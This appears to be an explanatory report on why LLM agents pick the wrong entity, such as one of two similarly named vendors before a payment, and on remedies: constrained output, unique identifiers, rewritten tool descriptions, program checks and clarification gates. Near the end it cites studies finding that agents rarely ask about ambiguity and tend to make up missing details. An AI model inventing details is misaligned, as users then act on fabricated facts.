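Suppose a model gives "Supply" a probability of 0.50, "Supplies" 0.40 and words that fit no listed name 0.10. Restricting the output to listed names raises "Supply" to 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 and "Supplies" to 0.44. If the first two probabilities were swapped, the restriction would raise the wrong firm's probability to 0.56.

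Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that restricting a model to a list of allowed answers can't lower the probability of the right answer, as long as the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same and the right answer is allowed. The last condition fails if the clerk names a firm that isn't on the list. A model that can only write listed names must pick a wrong one, so the allowed answers should include "none of these".

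Measured results are more mixed than one might expect from the proof. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small models on short problems and calendar bookings. The table compares accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format with accuracy when software enforced it. JSON and XML are two common formats for passing data between programs.

| Task and model | Format requested | Format enforced |
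|---|---|---|
| Calendar bookings, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Ray) | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Five kinds of short problem, three small models (Ray) | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words, Qwen3-8B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| The same, Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics in JSON, GPT-5.4 nano (Lee and colleagues) | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics in XML, GPT-5.4 nano | 86.2% | 29.5% |

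The calendar result is the most relevant to payments. Every booking was in the correct format with either method, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them all. Of the 104 wrong bookings under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in their duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a booking for 180 minutes.

If Nguyen and colleagues are right, enforcing the format can't have caused this by itself. The prompts may have differed, or the format may have ruled out the way the model would normally write a correct booking, for example by changing the spacing. A developer could easily make the same mistake, so the warning still applies in practice even if enforcing a format isn't harmful in principle.

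Lee and colleagues attribute most of the harm in open-weight models to requesting a format in the prompt, which lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6 points. Letting a model answer freely and then put its answer into the format recovered most of the loss. Most of the recent commercial models they tested lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

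For a vendor list, the best approach is probably to let the model reason freely and require only that its final answer be a name on the list. This keeps the required format from interfering with the model's reasoning, but bad reasoning can still lead to the wrong name. If the test showed that reasoning caused the error, turning thinking off would be a more direct remedy. For errors caused by prior knowledge, a suitable remedy would be an instruction to use only the supplied text.

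### Make the candidates easier to tell apart

In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how similar labels affect models. They gave models lists of 48 records and asked them to place each one in a hierarchy, such as a student under the right class in the right school. Labels could recur, so two schools might each have a Class 1. Models often put a whole record in another valid place, typically one whose path differed from the correct one by a single label.

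The researchers then made every label unique. Across 24 lists, the number of records put in a valid but wrong place fell from 111 to 8 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 91 to 36 for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. Similar labels had therefore caused many of these errors. But the number of entirely correct lists barely rose, because the models still left records out or put them outside the hierarchy.

Larger models did better with the repeated labels. Qwen3.5-27B got 20 of 24 lists entirely right, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions got none entirely right. Zhang and colleagues ran the larger models separately and don't attribute the difference to size alone.

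Unique labels can still be hard to copy. Many databases identify records by UUIDs, long random strings of about 24 tokens each. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale describes a test in which Claude Haiku had to group 200 items into 100 classes. It made an average of 48.5 errors with UUIDs and 5.5 when a program replaced them with short whole numbers, then converted them back. The larger Claude Opus 4 was 80% accurate with UUIDs and 100% accurate with whole numbers.

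Hale's company makes software for this kind of work. The averages come from only two runs, which produced 29 and 68 errors with UUIDs, and on a task half the size, UUIDs made no difference. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives similar advice and reports that Claude retrieves items more precisely when readable names or simple numbers replace random identifiers.

Numbering the two Northgates 14 and 31 on the list would prevent copying errors in which the model switches from one to the other halfway through a name. It wouldn't help if the model had already picked the wrong firm.

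Better descriptions are more useful for requests like "the people who do our printer paper". Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, studied a Microsoft agent that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email or people search. They had a language model rewrite the skills' descriptions using examples of past mistakes. The rewritten descriptions averaged 79.2 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missed choices, while hand-tuned ones averaged 79.4. The main gain was time, as a description took 3.8 minutes instead of 120.

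On a public set of about 16,000 tools with mostly crude descriptions, rewriting the descriptions added about 4.5 points when the system had to search the whole set, but less than one point when it chose from a short fixed list. A vendor list is more like the short fixed list. Rewriting did not help when two skills overlapped in purpose. It may also fail to make similar items more distinct. *JTPRO* (2026) rewrote the descriptions of 500 tools, including 37 groups with similar names, and the descriptions became more distinct in only 6 of those groups.

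### Check the record, or ask

A program can also check the model's choice before a payment goes out. If the model returns Northgate Supplies Ltd but the request contains "Northgate Supply Ltd", the program should hold the payment. This check catches the error whether it came from prior knowledge, the note or a paragraph of reasoning. It can also compare the invoice number and bank account with the chosen firm's record, which might reveal that the clerk typed the wrong name.

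Asking the model to check itself is less effective. Zhang and colleagues told two models to verify each record's full path before answering, and this worked no better than a general instruction to check.

When two candidates remain possible, the system can ask the user. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested this in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* with five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing one of several people called Alex. Models that had to act immediately chose the right tool every time but the wrong person or record in 26% of runs.

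The researchers then added a gate, which let a model act only if its best candidate *e*₁ was both convincing and clearly ahead of the runner-up *e*₂:

score(e₁) > τ and score(e₁) − score(e₂) > δ

Here τ is the lowest acceptable score and δ is the smallest acceptable lead. In the experiment, the models were prompted to apply this rule by comparing the candidates, without calculating exact scores. Wrong actions fell to zero, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74% to 31.7%. The gate prevented wrong actions in 78 runs and right ones in 127.

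The paper's 0% rate of unnecessary questions covers only tasks with a single plausible candidate. The gate held back 205 of 300 runs, but the right target was impossible to work out in only about 25 of them. The gate caused roughly 2.6 interruptions for every wrong action avoided. That many interruptions may be worthwhile for payments, but they would not be for opening documents.

Near-duplicate records caused no wrong actions even without the gate, while people or objects with the same or similar names caused them in 20% of runs. Most wrong actions involved calendar events that the models had to identify by date or version, or requests that fitted several targets equally well. So a gate that reacts only to similar names would often ask at the wrong time. A lookup before the gate would let the clerk's exact request through, even if the two Northgates got almost the same score.

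Models can't be relied on to ask without such a rule. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models asked too little, especially later in conversations, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking. Training helps somewhat. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a small model trained to ask better questions raised the average score on retail and airline tasks from 15.7 to 19.4.

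A test of clarifying questions needs to include requests the model should act on as well as requests it should ask about, as AgentAbstain does. Otherwise, a model that always asks would get a perfect score. The question should also describe the candidates, because a clerk asked "Which Northgate do you mean?" may easily repeat the same mistake, while a clerk asked "The stationer in Leeds or the caterer in York?" has a chance to notice it.
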